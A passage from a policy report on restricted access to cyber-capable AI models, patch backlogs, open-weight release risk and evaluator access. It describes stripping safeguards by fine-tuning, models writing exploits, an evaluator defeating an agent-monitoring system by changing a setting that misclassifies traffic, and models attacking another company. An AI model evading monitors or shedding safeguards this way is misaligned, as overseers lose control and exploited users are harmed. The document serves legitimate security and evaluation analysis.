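With these numbers, review is the slowest step, so whether the head start is useful depends on how fast the reviewers work. A model that found flaws faster would hardly help, because the flaws would wait longer for review. If maintainers could fix only 20 flaws a week, fixing them would be the slowest step instead.

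The example makes two assumptions that favor restricted access. It assumes that every user installs every fix, although an attacker may need only one unpatched flaw. It also assumes that attackers could not have found the flaws with the tools they already had. If a public model can find a flaw, restricting a better model gives defenders no head start in fixing it.

### What Glasswing's members found

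Anthropic published its first report on Glasswing on 22 May, halfway through the 90 days it had allowed itself. About 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two ratings. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical.

Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. It withheld most details because publishing a flaw before users have updated their software would help attackers. This is normal practice, but it means outsiders have to take the total on trust. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained about this in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and thought something about the data was suspicious.

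The browser maker Mozilla has had the clearest success. It found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview. The Swedish trade magazine etn.se's *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl* reports that 180 of these were severe, and that Mozilla fixed 423 flaws across all Firefox versions in April, compared with a record of 31 the year before. Mozilla controls its own code and can send updates directly to users, so it can move quickly from finding a flaw to delivering the fix.

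Much less is publicly known about what members of OpenAI's Daybreak programme have found or fixed. Most of the evidence about fixes comes from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, for which the company keeps a running count.

### From 37,966 possible flaws to 629 patches

Anthropic (2026) maintains a dashboard of flaws found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. The table compares the dashboard's 2 November figures with those from May, which come from Anthropic's report and a mailing-list post, Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

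| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,587 of 1,752 checked (high and critical only) | 6,009 of 6,376 checked |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | not measured | not measured |

Between those dates, the number of reported flaws without a known patch grew from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. In May Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. By November, more than five months later, almost 1,000 of the flaws reported by 22 May would still have no known patch even if all 629 patches were for flaws in that group.

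Some of those reports may never need a patch. At maintainers' request, Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them without checking them first, and Claude rated most of these as medium or low severity. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them. But it acknowledged in May that the low number of patches also reflected a real problem.

The flaws counted as "confirmed" include duplicates and flaws that maintainers will probably never fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Reviewers also often disagree with Claude about severity. In the May check, reviewers agreed with Mythos on 62.4% of the 1,752 flaws it had rated high or critical. In September, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared Claude's ratings with maintainers' ratings of the same flaws. His *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports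 that Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, while maintainers put 51.3% there.

Garrity's November update, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is harsher. Garrity counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, and only 15 of them are new since September. But over the same two months, the total on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629. Anthropic doesn't explain on the dashboard why the numbers differ, so Garrity is right to complain that they don't match, but it would be a mistake to conclude that repair had almost stopped.

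Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that it had itself listed twice. Garrity instead treats the more than 1,600 duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. The 18 published flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence for this worry.

### Repair is the bottleneck

Human review capacity was the first constraint, as in the worked example. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission in October that it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". At the time, Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

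Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects and sends the results to maintainers without human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version and judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but already known or duplicated, and one invalid. An engineer at OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, said the reports he received from Anthropic were as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

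The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, had a different experience. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), project lead Daniel Stenberg describes getting 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email on 5 November. The team confirmed five, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg considered the reports high quality but thought they classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. Two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed.

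Both results can be true because the check covered findings that Claude rated high or critical, whereas Claude rated 44 of the 45 findings in curl as low. When Anthropic sends maintainers a report without reviewing it, it saves its own time by using theirs, and they get the least in return when the finding is trivial.

In May, several maintainers told Anthropic that they had very little capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) dates the "high quality chaos" of AI-assisted reports to about March, before Anthropic announced Glasswing, so the project did not start the increase in reports. By October, curl's main maintainers felt close to their limit. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains their decision to have people report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that anyone could help. Attackers can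 then read about those flaws before a fix exists, which gives up the defenders' head start. This is a sensible trade for minor flaws, but it shows that overload can undermine the secrecy that a head start depends on.

Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw. That average presumably covers only the 75 flaws they had already patched, out of the 530 Anthropic had reported, so the typical wait is probably much longer.

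In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source patching largely because companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The product ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, at the time, so how repairs were organised seems to have affected their number more than access to the restricted model did.

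Companies have started to fund repairs. In March the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from seven technology companies to help maintainers handle reports, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank. In August Anthropic added $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. The credits pay for more use of Claude, which can help write and test patches, but they don't pay volunteers to take time off work to review the patches.

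Less is known about installation than about the other steps. Anthropic doesn't count installations, and says on its dashboard that a released patch may not be widely installed. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, warned in April that companies' patch cycles "were not built for this environment". A browser can update itself overnight, but a copy of curl inside an old factory controller may never be updated. With 629 patches released, all users are therefore safe from at most 629 of the known flaws.

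### How long does the head start last?

In April Anthropic expected that it would "not be long" before Mythos-level skills spread, and in May it predicted that many AI companies would "soon" have models with those skills. It gave no specific date in either statement.

Open-weight models are a useful measure of the lead because no developer can monitor or block attackers who use them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

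If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, an open-weight model would have matched it between early August and early November. This is a projection, since both estimates are from before August and neither is specific to Mythos. Defenders would have run out of time when Anthropic knew of roughly 400 open-source patches if the match came in early August, or about 630 if it came in early November. On either date, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched as far as it knew, and it had not yet reported most of the possible flaws on its list.

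The real lead could be longer, because Anthropic and several partners had been using Mythos for weeks before the announcement. But it could also be shorter. The public got Fable 5 in June, so an attacker who could get round its safeguards would have had to wait only about two months. The private chat group that reportedly got into Mythos on launch day didn't have to wait at all. Rival developers were also catching up. SiliconANGLE noted that OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 optimised for cybersecurity research in May. However, a competitor's model shortens the lead only if attackers can use it, and OpenAI limits access too.

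### Did the restricted model find more than public ones?

Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers could have found the same flaws with a public model, and the restriction gave defenders little benefit.

Stenberg, who created curl, was promised access to the restricted model Mythos but still didn't have it a month later, when someone with access offered to scan curl's code for him. Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Other AI tools had already helped the project fix 200 to 300 bugs. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, though he said it might be slightly better than earlier tools and that results could differ for other software, according to the Japanese trade site @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026).

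One explanation is that those tools had already removed the flaws that were easiest to find. This can only be part of the explanation, because many flaws remained. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort after the Mythos scan led to a release that fixed 18. SC Media's *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug* credits six of them to AISLE, one of the AI tools curl had used before Mythos. The oldest had been in curl's library since 2001, so it was presumably in the code Mythos scanned, and Mythos missed it. But this was a single scan, and a second might have found more.

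Curl also provides evidence on the other side. In October the project brought a release forward by a few weeks to fix a flaw it rated high severity. It had published only two flaws with that rating since 2021, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026). Anthropic found the new flaw, according to the 14 November 2026 issue of Stenberg's newsletter, *Daniel's week*. The earlier AI tools, the first Mythos scan and the community effort had all evidently missed it. The maintainers got a private report and kept the details secret until the fix was ready, which is how a head start should work. But Stenberg doesn't say which model Anthropic used, so we can't tell from this case whether the restricted model was necessary.

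The Firefox results seem to favour Mythos much more strongly. Anthropic's researchers reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6, a public model, found 22 flaws in two weeks, including 14 high-severity ones. Mozilla then found 271 while testing Mythos. But the two efforts may have differed in length, computing used and the team's experience. Asked why Mythos found 271 flaws in Firefox and one in curl, Stenberg said he didn't know enough to explain it.

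The evidence that Mythos outperforms public models is stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws. In Anthropic's earlier test on patched Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview produced working exploits far more often than Opus 4.6. Anthropic says public models can already find many flaws, but can't find the most sophisticated ones or exploit flaws as effectively as Mythos. The sceptics are probably right that defenders could have found many of the same flaws without Mythos. Restriction may still have been worthwhile, mainly because it kept attackers from using a model that was much better at writing exploits while those flaws were unpatched.

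### Why nobody can yet measure the effect

The benefit of restricting Mythos consists of attacks that did not happen, which Glasswing's figures can't measure because they cover only what defenders did with the model. If Anthropic had released it to everyone in April, its partners could have found the same 10,000 flaws, but criminals would have been looking for them too.

VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But attacks would also be rare if defenders had fixed the flaws in time, and attackers never exploit most published flaws.

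Glasswing members got usage credits as well as a new model, and the publicity led other organisations to scan their own code with public models. A simple comparison of members with non-members would mix these effects. It would also understate the benefit to non-members who use software that members have fixed.

Researchers could test the model's contribution fairly easily by giving a restricted model and the best public one the same code, budget and instructions, then asking maintainers to judge the findings without knowing which model produced them. The test should include code that AI tools had already searched, like curl, and code that nobody had scanned.

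A developer with more qualified applicants than places could measure the value of early access by admitting them in random order. Researchers would then compare the software maintained by those admitted early with the software maintained by those still waiting. For each group, they would count the serious flaws for which most users had installed a fix by the time open-weight models matched the restricted one. Both groups should get the same credits for public models, so that money doesn't explain the difference.

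Neither experiment would show what withholding the model from everyone else achieves, because a developer cannot release a model to some attackers and reliably keep it from a comparison group. Investigators could get partial evidence by recording, for each serious attack, which model the attacker used, if any, and whether a fix was available. If attackers mostly exploit flaws that victims could have fixed by installing an available update, faster updates would help more than a longer head start for defenders. If attackers mostly use open-weight models to exploit flaws that restricted models had found but nobody had repaired, defenders did get a head start, but it was too short to complete the repairs.

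## Who should be able to hold the weights?

Defenders lose their head start when attackers can download a model as good as the restricted one. How long an access programme protects people therefore depends partly on who holds the weights of similar models, including other companies' models.

A developer that hands over weights can no longer enforce its safeguards or monitor how people use the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al., 2026) reports that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Researchers have developed defences against such tampering, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo them. A developer can correct a fault in a hosted model for every user at once, but a correction to published weights reaches only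 people who choose to install it.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but can't take them back after release. When the evidence about a model is unclear, waiting keeps both options available, though users lose whatever they could have done with the weights in the meantime.

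### Between secrecy and open download

| Option | What the developer still controls | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning | The weights, the training and all later use | The customer's training examples weaken the safeguards |
| Weights in a customer's secured environment | The contract, and perhaps the keys that decrypt the weights | An insider copies the file, or misuse goes unseen |
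| Research-only licence | The legal terms | Holders ignore the terms |
| Gated download | Who gets a copy first | An approved person passes it on |
| Delayed release | The date | Defenders need longer than the delay |
| Copy for a government | What the agreement reserves, which may be little | Spies steal it, or an agency uses it in ways the developer forbids |

Hosted fine-tuning is the only option in the table that keeps the weights on the developer's machines. Tse and colleagues warn that even with this option, ordinary training data can accidentally weaken a model's guardrails. The developer should therefore test the fine-tuned model again before the customer uses it.

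A bank that can't send data outside its building may want the weights on its own servers. In principle, encryption could stop the model from running there without the developer's authorisation, but nobody has demonstrated this for a frontier model. Without such protection, the developer has to trust the customer's staff not to leak the weights. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models.

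In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model as a gated download to researchers who applied, under a research-only licence. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan. As with logins, each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. A developer can block a leaked login, but after a single leak of the weights it can no longer control who has them.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai postponed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Vetted security partners tested the model before Z.ai published the weights on 28 August.

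Two weeks is long enough to test a model and start reporting flaws, but not to fix most of them. In Glasswing's worked example, writing and installing a fix took eight weeks. Z.ai also spent the delay strengthening safeguards that anyone with the weights could later remove.

Governments sometimes get copies of the weights too. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to run one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. A weapons laboratory may guard the weights better than most companies would, but the developer has to trust it to follow the agreement.

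### How secure are closed weights?

Keeping weights closed only helps if attackers can't steal them. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation RAND, proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, each defined by the attackers a developer could probably withstand:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who attack whichever target is easiest.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
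- SL4: routine operations by the most capable state agencies.
- SL5: those agencies' top-priority operations.

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises a report that identified 38 ways to attack model weights and estimated how feasible each was for each kind of attacker. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A developer can't reach a given security level by strengthening only one defence, because an attacker can choose another route.

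Developers say little about which RAND security level they have reached. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 11 of the 12 companies with published safety policies covered weight security in them. Google DeepMind's policy at the time recommended levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do, but this doesn't show which level the company had reached. As of early December 2026, no leading developer appeared to have published an independently checked level. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that some weights are still stored on researchers' laptops.

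There was also no well-documented public case of an outsider stealing a leading developer's closed weights. This is only mildly reassuring, since a state that succeeded would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Protecting the weights may not be enough. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some of the know-how behind a model can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A rival with enough computing power could then use that know-how to train a similar model.

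### The case for open weights

Privacy is probably the strongest argument for letting customers hold the weights. A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its records to anyone or accept a developer's retention period. OpenAI's and Anthropic's new monitoring systems make hosted models more private, but a customer still has to trust the company's design.

Open weights also protect users from sudden withdrawal. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline in June 2026, customers could not keep them running, as they could have with downloaded models. Defenders can also adapt an open model to their own systems and use it in an emergency without asking permission.

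Researchers need the weights for much of the work on how models reason internally, and to check developers' claims independently. Many of these studies could use a model that is a few months old, so the need for them is a stronger reason to publish weights eventually than to publish them on the day a model is released.

Open weights spread control over AI more widely. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build frontier models and that many can't afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. Organizations that have the weights can adapt a model to a local language or legal system that a large developer might ignore.

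Companies already rely on these advantages. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report that found US models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. In August 2026, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but its figures also leave out companies that run open models privately.

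The benefits of open weights are unevenly spread. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum for running that model at 217 GB, far more than an ordinary laptop can handle. Small users have to rent access from a hosting company, which may impose its own conditions. But they can choose between hosts, and competition keeps prices down.

### The case against open weights

The main objection to publishing weights is that their misuse is irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but raises concerns about highly motivated attackers. Tse and colleagues explain that a few such people are enough, because a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download.

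The developer of an open model can't see when someone misuses the model, so it can't warn victims or identify the person responsible. Attackers may also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Developers can reduce the risk by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, as Evo 2's developers did with viral genomes. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences, though it doesn't stop users from giving the model the missing information later. Filtering is harder to apply to cybersecurity, because a model that understands code well enough to repair it can probably also break it.

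Even so, the objection is strongest in biology, because defenders there can't respond as quickly as they can in cybersecurity.

### What did GLM-5.3 add?

We can apply the marginal-risk test to GLM-5.3 by asking what attackers could do after Z.ai published the weights on 28 August that they couldn't do before. The table gives Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3, its open-weight predecessor and Anthropic's restricted model, as reported in Cornelißen and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

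| | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed, six-hour limit) | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Compared with a model attackers could already download, GLM-5.3 helped them only slightly more in finding flaws but much more in exploiting them, though it was still well behind Mythos.

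Anthropic's tests also found a large improvement in exploitation. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits for part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On another Anthropic benchmark, it succeeded in 4% of 100 tasks, none of which GLM-5.2 had managed. In a separate experiment, a smaller version combined two known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

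The safeguards did little to limit these gains. The original model refused a direct malicious request, but a version that Anthropic had altered complied in every case tested. Other developers published altered versions within days of the release.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in making open ones look dangerous. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.3 and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. CAISI put it about four months behind the best US models, including those available only to vetted users.

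Despite this lag, the GLM-5.3 release probably added substantial risk compared with what attackers could otherwise get, such as GLM-5.2, public models with safeguards, and stolen accounts. The added risk probably comes especially from criminal groups with the money to run the model but not the skill to write their own exploits. Tse and colleagues suggest lighter checks for open models well below the closed frontier, but most attackers can't use the restricted models at that frontier, so it is a less useful baseline. Z.ai helped to write the framework, which presents the GLM-5.3 release as an example of careful practice.

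The release also helped defenders who couldn't get into Glasswing or Daybreak. Z.ai says the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. A longer delay would have kept most of this benefit if Z.ai had used the time to report flaws and give more defenders hosted access. An eight-week delay would have been easier to justify than a two-week one, though any delay would have achieved less if a rival was about to publish an equally capable model.

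### Which weights does US policy cover?

US export rules have focused on closed weights. The Biden administration's Framework for AI Diffusion, issued in January 2025, dealt mainly with chips, but it would also have required licences to export the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It exempted published weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. In June 2026 the government applied export controls to two particular models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both closed.

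The voluntary testing framework that followed Executive Order 14409 reportedly has the same gap. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* cites people familiar with a 4 August White House meeting, where officials told AI companies that the framework would not cover open-weight models. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) adds that the exclusion applies "at least for now". *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says that exempt models might still face review if their capabilities jump. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the government had not published the framework by 13 October, so these accounts depend on unnamed sources.

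There are practical reasons for the exclusion. Chinese developers have little reason to submit models to a voluntary American review, and burdening American open releases could push more users towards Chinese models. Another article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be easy to evade, and that the mode of release should instead depend on each model's risks.

According to an article in Tech Policy Press, banning open models would be a terrible idea, but there is no reason to exempt them from requirements to reduce risk. This seems right. Publishing a model's weights doesn't make its ability to write exploits any safer, so an exemption for open models removes scrutiny where mistakes are hardest to correct.

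The government can still test open models after publication. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release and published its assessment of GLM-5.3 after a similar interval. These tests can warn defenders, but by then anyone may already have the weights.

The strictest tiers may therefore cover only models whose makers choose to keep them closed. A defender might need two certified testers and a recent client report to use one model, while an attacker downloads a slightly weaker one anonymously. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* raises the question of whether restricting one provider controls a capability at all, or only who can get it easily. The restriction can do both in the months before an open model catches up. After that, it achieves little unless the restricted model has moved further ahead.

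One way to narrow the gap is to make open releases more predictable. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that leading American developers get antitrust protection so they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish the weights of capable models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The schedule would give defenders a date to work towards, but it wouldn't bind developers in China.

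The United States has so far avoided restricting those developers' models directly. In November 2026, the administration was considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI (The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). China may restrict the models first. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was weighing export restrictions that would include open-weight models. If China adopted these restrictions, the restricted American models might keep their lead for longer, but companies and researchers around the world would lose their main source of new open weights.

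## What access do independent testers and researchers need?

CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.3, because anyone could download the weights. Outsiders who want to test a closed model before its release depend on the developer, which decides what they see and for how long. If they see too little, they may miss a dangerous ability and falsely reassure everyone else. But testers with extensive access could leak what they see, or a thief could steal their login.

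### What each kind of access can reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued early on that testers need more than a model's outputs. With black-box access, testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and their choices reflect their assumptions about what might go wrong. They can also misread why a model gave an answer, because they can't see what produced it.

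*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places grey-box access between black-box and white-box access. Grey-box access gives testers a partial view of the model's internals and lets them fine-tune the model on their own examples. Each kind of access helps testers answer a different question.

| What the tester gets | A question that requires it |
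|---|---|
| The public product | Do the safeguards hold up for an ordinary user? |
| The model before release | Does it have a dangerous ability that the developer should deal with before launch? |
| A version without safeguards | Did the model fail a task because it couldn't do it, or because it refused? |
| The model's full written reasoning | Did the model reason its way to failing on purpose? |
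| Fine-tuning | What could the model do after somebody retrained it to cause harm? |
| Internal activity and weights | Does the model represent something that its answers and written reasoning leave out? |
| The company's staff, records and systems | Does the company properly monitor its own use of the model? |

For dangerous-capability evaluations, the version without safeguards usually matters most, since a refusal doesn't show what an attacker could get.

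Grey-box access can also include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next token. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in every 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, while attackers who together ask a million times will see it about 100 times. With log-probabilities, the tester can calculate the chance of that answer directly, but they have to know which answer to look for.

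Deeper access isn't always necessary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it shows how the system behaves in practice, works however the model is built, and carries fewer risks than access to the internals. To find out whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice, a tester mostly needs its answers. The case for deeper access is strongest when a tester wants to conclude that a model can't do something, since a few failed attempts are weak evidence of that.

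### How much time testers get, and with which version

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. The companies must give these evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. For most evaluations, the code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate time.

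Testers have often had much less than this. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive people, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues explain that testers with so little time can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. But a longer testing period can delay the release, and the developer may keep changing the model during that time, so that the public gets a different version from the one the evaluators tested.

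The code is much vaguer about access than about time. It describes "appropriate" as best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, without saying what any of these involve. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching them to three access levels:

- AL1: black-box access and minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update.
- AL2: grey-box access and substantial information, for a model with much greater capabilities.
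- AL3: white-box access and comprehensive information, for a step-change in capabilities or a release decision that depends on the results.

These levels would make it easier to describe what access a tester received. But if black-box access counts as best practice, and best practice counts as appropriate, a company could argue that it complies with the code while showing evaluators very little.

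Government institutes have generally had better access than other outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes pre-release tests by CAISI and the UK institute as examples of deeper access, although outside testers rarely get a model more than a few weeks before launch. The UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Neither institute appears to have published rules on who decides what it may say about an unreleased model, so readers can't tell whether a developer could have blocked an unfavourable finding.

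For a pre-release evaluation, OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, according to a commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, an online essay from mid-2026. A METR employee wrote in the same discussion that METR always reports which version it tested, and treated editorial control as a condition of its work. Other researchers in the discussion objected that METR had not said whether it could use Fable without the safeguards that restrict AI research. Apollo said that it could not use Fable this way. Evaluators should be free to disclose such limits, because readers need to know what access a tester lacked before they can judge a reassuring result.

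### The UK institute loses its early access

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The company said in its announcement that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to include other partners.

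A senior official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The argument makes sense for foreign customers, who might use a powerful model before US defenders are ready for it. It is weaker for a testing institute, whose findings could help the US government protect those systems.

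The White House reversed its position in October. But the institute still tests models only because companies volunteer them, so it could lose access again the next time a company comes under pressure from its own government. A formal agreement between the two governments, with a time limit on any American review, would give the institute more security than a company's goodwill can. (Governments' influence over which commercial customers get a model is a separate matter.)

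### Evaluators inside the companies

Even with access to a version without safeguards, a tester learns little about how a company uses the model internally. Developers increasingly let their own models write code and run experiments, often long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught problems that arose earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs.

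Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company, with access to its systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early trials. In one of them, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found several new weaknesses. For example, changing a single setting could cause Anthropic to misclassify an agent's traffic, making it much less likely that anyone would check it. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

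The other trial was more limited. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had attacked another company. They could ask staff questions, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the original set proved inadequate. But they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

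In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors did the same. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised evaluators employee-like access too. The heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed only general support.

Anthropic acted on its promise on 15 October, giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News'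 *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Anthropic has in effect created tiered access for evaluators. In the bottom tier, groups such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. In October, METR was the only evaluator in the top tier. This arrangement could bias what the public hears, because Anthropic can suppress an unfavourable review from the bottom tier but would probably approve a favourable one. It would help if Anthropic published a list of all the reviews it had commissioned, including those it did not allow evaluators to publish.

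Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the developer they assess or depend on it financially. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, so one that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism, even if it has full control over its report.

Six people also can't look at everything. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks, which Anthropic had compared itself to, get whole teams of resident examiners. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. This is a fair reason to be cautious about a report that finds no problems, but less of a reason to doubt the problems METR does find, since one person found several in three weeks.

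Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. They want evaluators to get any information they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason for refusing. If the company doesn't fix a serious problem, the evaluators should be able to take it to the board and, if that fails, to a government body. Being able to go to the government would matter most in a dispute, because a company that hosts evaluators voluntarily can otherwise ignore them or make them leave.

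### The auditors promised in the White House accord

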